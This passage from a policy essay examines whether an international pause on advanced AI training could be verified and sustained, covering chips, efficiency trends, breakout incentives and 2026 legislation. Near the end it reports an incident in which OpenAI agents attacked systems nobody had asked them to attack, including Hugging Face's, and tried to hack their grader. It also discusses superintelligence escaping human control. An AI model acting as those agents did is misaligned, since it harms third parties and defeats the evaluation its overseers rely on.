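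Official warnings about removing AI concern a smaller task, replacing particular models that companies already use. In November 2026 the chairmen of two US House committees published a joint report on the use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, wrote that the report warned that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the foreword, as published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), that time and cost refer to earlier foreign technology, such as Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to replace. According to the foreword, replacing AI models "can take months of work".

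The estimate of months covers replacing models in the products that use them. Eliminating every copy would be a much larger task, and may be impossible. The chairmen point out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products, so the results are much harder to trace than a piece of equipment. They add that a user can strip the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

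Governments could still make released models less useful by forbidding companies to offer them as a service and by guarding large clusters of chips. Sixteen chips can run a model but can't serve millions of customers, so these measures would limit how much people used the models without removing the capability.

### Chips

A small number of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Barnett thinks it would be much easier to track new chips than to find those already sold. Most existing computing power is in relatively few large data centres, but smuggled chips leave no formal records, and governments may keep some chips at military sites they won't open to inspectors. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection of nuclear sites under the START treaties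 despite deep distrust.

Chips also resemble enrichment plants, although this comparison is again an inference. In both cases, inspectors can find the big installations, the same equipment has civilian and forbidden uses, and closing all of it would end a valuable industry. Barnett suggests that governments could, as a last resort, switch their chips off and let rivals check that they stay off.

Scher and colleagues suggest that rebuilding the industry could take a decade, which is longer than most estimates for building a crude nuclear bomb. They give no calculation for this figure, and it refers to the time needed to build something more powerful than existing AI. Returning to today's level could be much quicker, because the released weights would still be stored on drives and nobody would have to repeat the training. A government that had hidden 16 chips could run the weights immediately.

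### Data, methods and people

Much of the text used for training is on the public internet, and many copies exist. Increasingly, the value comes from how companies filter and mix this text and produce new examples for the skills they want. Governments might be able to restrict access to the resulting private collections. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its data.

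*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists several smaller projects, including OLMo and Marin, that release their weights, data and code so that others can repeat or modify the work. Their models are not the most capable, but the releases amount to complete working instructions for building a language model.

Surviving models can also replace lost data. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the output of a better one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier language model and used 3% of the compute. The House chairmen say that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect the output of leading American models for distillation. If governments sealed the private data but left the models in use, people could recover part of what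 the models had learned from it.

Nobody can withdraw a published method, although governments can restrict new research. Scher and colleagues cite existing limits on publishing nuclear research as a precedent. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research their treaty would ban, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Barnett adds that a government would struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret project unnoticed.

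### A training run that keeps shrinking

A limit on chips weakens as training methods improve. Suppose a training run needs 10²⁷ operations and uses 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together the chips do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so the run takes 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days. If better methods cut the operations needed threefold each year, after four years the same result takes 81 times fewer operations, and the same chips can produce it in under 4 days.

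If a treaty allowed nobody more than 1,000 chips, the original run would take 79 years, but four years later an equivalent run would take about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar example in which training becomes three times as efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate:

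| Yearly cut in operations needed | 100,000 chips, after 4 years | 1,000 chips, after 4 years | Time until the run fits under a cap of 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 289 days | 79 years | Never |
| 1.5-fold | 57 days | 16 years | 17 years |
| 2.5-fold | 7 days | 2 years | 7.5 years |
| 3-fold | Under 4 days | 1 year | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 42 minutes | 3 days | 3 years |

A treaty that limited only chips and training runs would therefore halt progress only temporarily, unless governments kept lowering the limits. This is why Scher and colleagues propose restricting research too. They warn that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

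### How fast efficiency grows, and why

An influential 2024 study gave a central estimate that AI efficiency improves threefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reached about the same figure from the falling prices of running open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, and says that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency triples while compute grows fivefold, the combined gain is 15-fold a year, and efficiency accounts for about two-fifths of it on a logarithmic scale. The efficiency gains could continue even if compute were capped.

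Newer estimates disagree in both directions. In February 2026, Ho's best guess was about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) pooled four estimates and got about 2.5, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Tadepalli was mainly interested in the cost of running models, while Ho was estimating the cost of training them. Ho's estimate is closer to the quantity that matters for a training cap, but he says the evidence behind it is poor.

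MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure. It measures the rate of decline in the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability. Over four years, 60-fold annual gains would reduce the 79-year run on 1,000 chips to about three minutes, which suggests that such a rate should not be extrapolated very far. But a country trying to recover a capability after a halt would also be catching up. It would know that the capability was achievable and might have a surviving model to learn from, so it could progress faster than those who got there first.

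Ho explains that the data are weak because companies often keep their training compute secret and researchers have to draw trend lines through a handful of models. In one comparison, two models were released about a month apart, and the later one used a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair gives an absurd 5¹²-fold improvement a year. A critic of one of Ho's papers argued that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower than the paper estimated.

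The causes are also disputed. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. They removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. These improvements, together with others from the literature, explained less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, or about 1.5-fold a year.

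Most of the remainder seems to come from methods that help more as training runs get bigger. The main one is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage was about 8-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. If this is typical, part of the apparently steady progress from invention has come from growth in compute, and a cap on compute would slow efficiency gains as well. The lower rows of the table would then be too pessimistic.

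This is encouraging for supporters of a pause, but the experiments used tiny models, and Ho notes that the conclusions depend on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Ho also thinks better data explains much of the recent progress, since models kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute. A single discovery can still matter a great deal, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

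A treaty's designers would need to know which explanation is right. A cap on compute would prevent much of the further progress if most of the gains come from bigger training runs. If most come from better data, the treaty would also have to cover the companies that prepare that data, many of whose employees would not call themselves AI researchers.

### Whether AI expertise would fade

Some skill in weapons work is tacit and disappears when nobody practises it. AI development probably involves tacit knowledge too. Ho quotes an OpenAI researcher saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Judging which ideas will work at large scale presumably takes experience of large training runs, and under a cap nobody would get that experience. A generation later, engineers might have to relearn how to keep 100,000 chips working together for most of a year.

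Several facts suggest that AI skills would fade more slowly than nuclear weapons skills. The United States had only about 50 fully experienced warhead designers at the height of the Cold War, whereas thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to advanced AI. More of the work in AI is also recorded, because a training program is a set of exact instructions. A drawing of a warhead part leaves out the machinist's judgement, and the engineers who remade Fogbank, a warhead material, at first left out an impurity they had not known about. Saved code would preserve even the details its developers had not noticed, provided someone had kept compatible hardware, software and data. The treaty would also allow smaller training runs and specialised systems such as self-driving cars, which would keep related skills in practice, as a civilian nuclear industry does for weapons skills. However,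 nobody has observed how fast AI skills decay, because no country has stopped training large models for decades and then started again.

The biggest difference from nuclear weapons is that a stored AI model can explain in 2060 whatever it could explain in 2026, while retired weapons designers forget and die. The model can also do some of the development work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days by mid-2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI's researchers interpret the increase as a sign of help from AI. Barnett concludes that if AI can automate AI research, restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective.

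Tadepalli's paper models AI research with the number of chips and human researchers held fixed, to test whether progress could accelerate by itself if AI did the research. For that to happen, AI must take over more kinds of research task and do them more efficiently, both fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability, and the model leaves out shortages of chips for experiments and training, which a pause would deliberately create. Another Epoch study suggests that the difficulty of dividing work among millions of automated researchers could also limit progress.

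An AI model needs much less ability to preserve expertise than to accelerate research, because it only has to help people repeat what others did before the halt. It would lack tricks that companies never published and be of little use to someone without chips. But if its weights were open, it could keep much of the field's working knowledge available for as long as a copy survived. Waiting for experts to retire is therefore a less promising way to lengthen rebuilding times for AI than for nuclear weapons, and it becomes less promising with each release of a model better at research.

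## Whether an AI pause would hold

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would leave AI chips, published methods and existing models in place. A major AI power could therefore abandon it, send the inspectors home and start training a stronger model soon afterwards. Applied to AI, Schell's argument is that the country's rivals would do the same, so it would gain little by leaving. Schelling's argument is that every government would expect the others to resume and would try to do so first, because even a short lead might be decisive. Ford has since written on this subject too, with Craig Wiener, in *Thinking about Strategy in an Artificial Superintelligence Arms Race* (2025).

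### What a lead would be worth

If two powers can train models equally fast, a violator's lead lasts about as long as its secret, as a nuclear monopoly would. Suppose the rival notices after a month. More training compute and better methods have together produced gains of roughly 15-fold a year, or about 25% a month, so the violator would have a slightly better model for a few weeks, as Schell would expect. But if AI did most of the research and progress ran ten times as fast, the same month would bring a 9.5-fold gain. The tenfold figure is hypothetical, but some acceleration is already happening. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

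Even a large lead is decisive only if the leader can use it to stop others from catching up. The winner of Schelling's race could bomb its rival's weapons plants, and the winner of an AI race might disable its rival's data centres by hacking. However, an AI pause would begin in a world that still had nuclear weapons, so a country that fell behind could threaten nuclear retaliation. The forum essay *Please don't win the AI race* argues that this protection might fail, because an American superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at every mental task) could cripple China's ability to strike back. China would therefore have to take drastic action before the system was finished. Nobody knows whether AI could do this, but a government might act out of fear that it could.

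Scher and colleagues think a lead would be harmful, because they expect a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to escape human control, whoever builds it. A government that agreed with them would have no reason to race, even if its rival did. But it would also have no reason to match a violator, which Schell's argument requires it to do, because a second superintelligence would cause a second disaster. Their treaty therefore depends on stopping the violator, first with diplomacy and sanctions and then, if necessary, by disrupting its project.

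A pause would be hardest to keep if governments disagreed about the value of a lead. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In the two-state game, a government that believed this would race whatever the other side did. A government that thinks superintelligence would kill everyone cannot count on such a rival to hold back.

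History doesn't firmly support either view. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) points out that four years as the only nuclear power gave the United States unparalleled influence, but the arms race that followed brought it closer to destruction than ever before. A leader in AI might likewise gain a lot briefly but end up less safe.

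### How AI breakout differs from nuclear breakout

| | Rebuilding nuclear weapons | Resuming AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Inspectors can look for plants and fissile material, but a hidden warhead is small | Large data centres are easy to find, but what their chips are doing is hard to see from outside |
| Warning time | Perhaps months for a crude bomb if material is in storage, otherwise years | Perhaps months if the chips remain, a decade or more if governments have removed them |
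| Change over time | Rebuilding slows as skills fade | Training gets easier as methods improve |
| Protection against attack | Deep tunnels protect stored material better than working plants | Data centres are exposed, but weights are easy to copy and hide |
| Civilian value | Power stations have it, warheads do not | Nearly all AI has it |
| Number of actors | Nine armed states and dozens with some latency | Mainly American and Chinese companies, with others some way behind |

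Inspectors of AI would have no equivalent of a seal on a drum of plutonium, because a data centre could run a permitted model for customers one day and train a forbidden one the next. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips, while engineers developed tamper-resistant mechanisms to distinguish training a model from running one. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) draws on more than fifty years of international nuclear inspections and over a dozen agreements. It focuses on AI development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, because rules on this look relatively easy to verify. That advantage would disappear if better methods let developers use far fewer chips.

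Companies could also admit observers. Amodei proposes that independent evaluators work inside each leading AI company with almost the same access as employees. Anthropic has committed to this, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would follow, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported. Evaluators working inside a company would notice things that a visiting inspector would miss. But they would be checking safety practices at American companies, and a pause would need equally good access in China.

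Warning time is less useful for AI because nobody knows which training run would produce a decisive or uncontrollable system. For nuclear weapons, the IAEA can say that 25 kg of highly enriched uranium might make a bomb. Scher and colleagues admit that they do not know how long it would take to get from today's best models to a decisive or uncontrollable one. A violator might train for six months and end up with only a slightly better model. That prospect should discourage some governments from cheating, but a frightened rival would not want to wait for the result.

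An AI pause would have fewer governments to persuade at first. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the limits elsewhere, a third country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The United States and China could therefore start a pause on their own, but it could not last long unless other countries joined. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement puts the two on an executive council, which other countries could join, and relies on their influence to bring in nearly everyone else.

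### Deterring a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed in 2025 that governments could deter each other without a treaty, through what it called "mutual assured AI malfunction". A state that saw a rival making a bid for superintelligence would first sabotage the project secretly, then use open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres only as a last resort. If every state expected its rivals to respond this way, none would make a bid.

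*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which states might also corrupt a rival's model during training or attack its chip supply. The arrangement would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage what the other was building.

Schell wanted weapons factories to survive an attack so that the victim could match the violator. Deterrence by sabotage, by contrast, needs data centres to remain vulnerable, because it relies on the threat of stopping the violator. But this vulnerability brings back Schelling's problem, since a government could wreck its rival's data centres first and then train without competition. The main restraint on such an attack would be the rival's nuclear weapons, which Schelling's disarmed states would not have had.

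*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives three precedents for sabotage: Allied operations against Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War, and later cyberattacks on those of Iran and North Korea. These precedents are not very encouraging, because although Germany never built a bomb, North Korea did, and Iran was weeks from having bomb material when Israel and the United States resorted to air strikes. Sabotage may slow a determined government without stopping it, so a state that relied on sabotage might have to keep attacking for as long as it wanted the pause to last.

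*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence, unlike a race, would slow both sides down. But it objects that secret sabotage may stop working as AI improves monitoring and companies get better at protecting their projects. The only remaining threat would then be a missile attack, which the paper argues is dangerously unstable. A threat to bomb a nuclear power over a training run would also be hard to believe, much like NATO's threat of nuclear war over Hamburg.

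A treaty could make such threats less necessary by letting inspectors see what each side was doing, but it would not remove the temptation to race. Scher and colleagues write that world leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The treaty they propose could therefore fail through the kind of race Schelling described.

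### A sudden jump when the pause ends

A common argument against pausing AI development is that factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep improving methods during the pause, so a developer could use all the accumulated chips and methods at once when it ended.

Suppose a three-year pause stops only large training runs, while the compute available for the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year and methods keep getting three times as efficient each year.

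| What continues during the pause | Possible jump after three years |
|---|---|
| Growth in compute and better methods | 3,375-fold |
| Growth in compute only | 125-fold |
| Better methods only | 27-fold |
| Neither | None |

The largest figure is probably too high. Part of the fivefold growth came from companies spending more on each training run, and investors might buy fewer chips if nobody could train with them. Much of the improvement in methods also seems to have depended on larger runs.

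After the jump, AI would be no more advanced than it would have been without the pause, but developers would have covered three years of progress in one step, without the intermediate models that might have revealed what was going wrong. Whether this is worse than no pause depends on what people learned during the pause. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to show the dangers that now matter. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are much more informative and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But some problems may appear only in models more capable than any that exist when a pause begins, and a longer pause would not reveal those.

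Limits on research and chips can make the jump smaller. The MIRI draft's restrictions on research should remove much of the 27-fold gain, but the draft lets the industry keep making chips, so the stock of chips could grow. A stricter treaty could also cap production. Governments could also raise the training limit gradually. If they let the largest training run triple every six months, a stored gain of 3,375-fold would take about 3.7 years to use up, leaving time to test each generation.

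A state that breaks out would ignore that timetable. It could immediately use all the research and chips that had accumulated, so the reward for resuming first would grow each year the pause lasted. A pause that stops only training would therefore become more like Schelling's world over time, even if it began like Schell's. A pause that also limited research and the number of chips would keep the reward smaller, but it would place a greater burden on everyone who complied.

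### The case against a pause

Opponents can argue that a pause would delay medical advances. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If this forecast is even roughly right, many people would die during a pause of several years who could otherwise have been saved. The MIRI draft would keep existing models and allow specialised medical systems, but it might still delay discoveries that need more capable general-purpose AI. Nuclear disarmament has no comparable medical downside.

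Opponents of a pause can argue that what a country loses by pausing is certain, while the gain in safety depends on other countries' honesty. Hiding a large project would be hard in a country with a free press and independent courts, and easier in a closed one. David Sacks, a former Trump official, argues that slowing down just lets adversaries catch up. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes Amodei's concession that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China's. In a December comparison, Raschka put the best Chinese open-weight model about three months behind the best closed model, which leaves little room to slow down.

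A pause would also give governments new powers, because they would have to find every large cluster of chips, monitor its use and question researchers about their work. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers, that inspections could leak secrets, and that the United States would give up its lead. They answer that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence, a far greater concentration of power. This answer is good only if superintelligence is both possible and fairly near. Someone who doubts either will think the pause creates a large surveillance system to prevent something that was not going to happen.

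Opponents of a full halt can also propose a slowdown. Amodei wants to slow progress and have independent evaluators confirm that companies are taking enough time over safety. He thinks the easiest agreement with China would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thinks it would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to agree on a limit to how fast AI can build better AI. He compares this limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each country its deterrent, and argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage.

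A violator would have less to gain under a speed limit than under a complete halt, because everyone else would still be advancing. But a speed limit might be harder to enforce. Inspectors would have to judge how quickly models were improving, whereas under a halt any very large training run would be a violation. Scher and colleagues also warn against waiting, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one, and that would require much more intrusive inspection.

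The opponents' case is very strong against one country pausing alone, which even Scher and colleagues expect to gain only about six months. It is weaker against a pause that the United States and China can both verify, because neither would be giving its lead to the other. The remaining question is whether the value of faster progress outweighs the chance of catastrophe. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny, or that a few more years would not reduce it, could reasonably prefer faster progress and the medicines it could bring.

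### Legislation and talks in 2026

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied attempts to control nuclear energy between 1944 and 1951, including the Baruch Plan. They found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, but that the support may be "tenuous and cynical". Such schemes become more realistic when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics seems to be in crisis. By 1946 people had seen what the bomb did to two cities, but Zaidi and Dafoe caution that future technologies may not do visible harm before governments try to control them.

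AI had a much smaller warning in 2026. According to Amodei, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal. Amodei's essay, published on 12 September, gave this incident as one of two reasons to slow down. Within nine hours, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed it. Berkowitz suggested that companies might have no other way to avoid a crackdown on worse terms. Sacks said that if the companies did not slow down voluntarily, the call to do so was a bid for favourable regulation or an election stunt. The support may well be sincere, but it is too recent for anyone to know whether it is tenuous.

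On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, though it might struggle to prove that no copy of the weights survived.

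Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. It had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first. Reason magazine reported in November that Casar now called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. The Sanders bill would make it American policy to seek an international ban, but the domestic pause would take effect without one. Other countries could therefore keep training AI in the meantime, a situation that both Amodei and Scher and colleagues warn about.

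Trump told the UN that week that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, but then agreed with Xi Jinping, China's president, to hold talks on AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries would discuss the technology's risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. On 11 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither report mentions a limit on training. But the incident channel could be useful under a later pause, because a government could use it to ask about a suspicious data centre before deciding whether to resume its own training.

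International control of nuclear technology was also only partial. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) recounts that the UN commission set up to control atomic energy closed in 1952, and that the much weaker IAEA followed in 1957. It suggests that limited, targeted enforcement may also be more feasible for AI than a single powerful international monopoly. But eleven years passed between the Baruch Plan and the IAEA. If training became three times as efficient every year for that long, a run that needs 10²⁷ operations today would need fewer than 10²², too few for the MIRI draft to require any monitoring.
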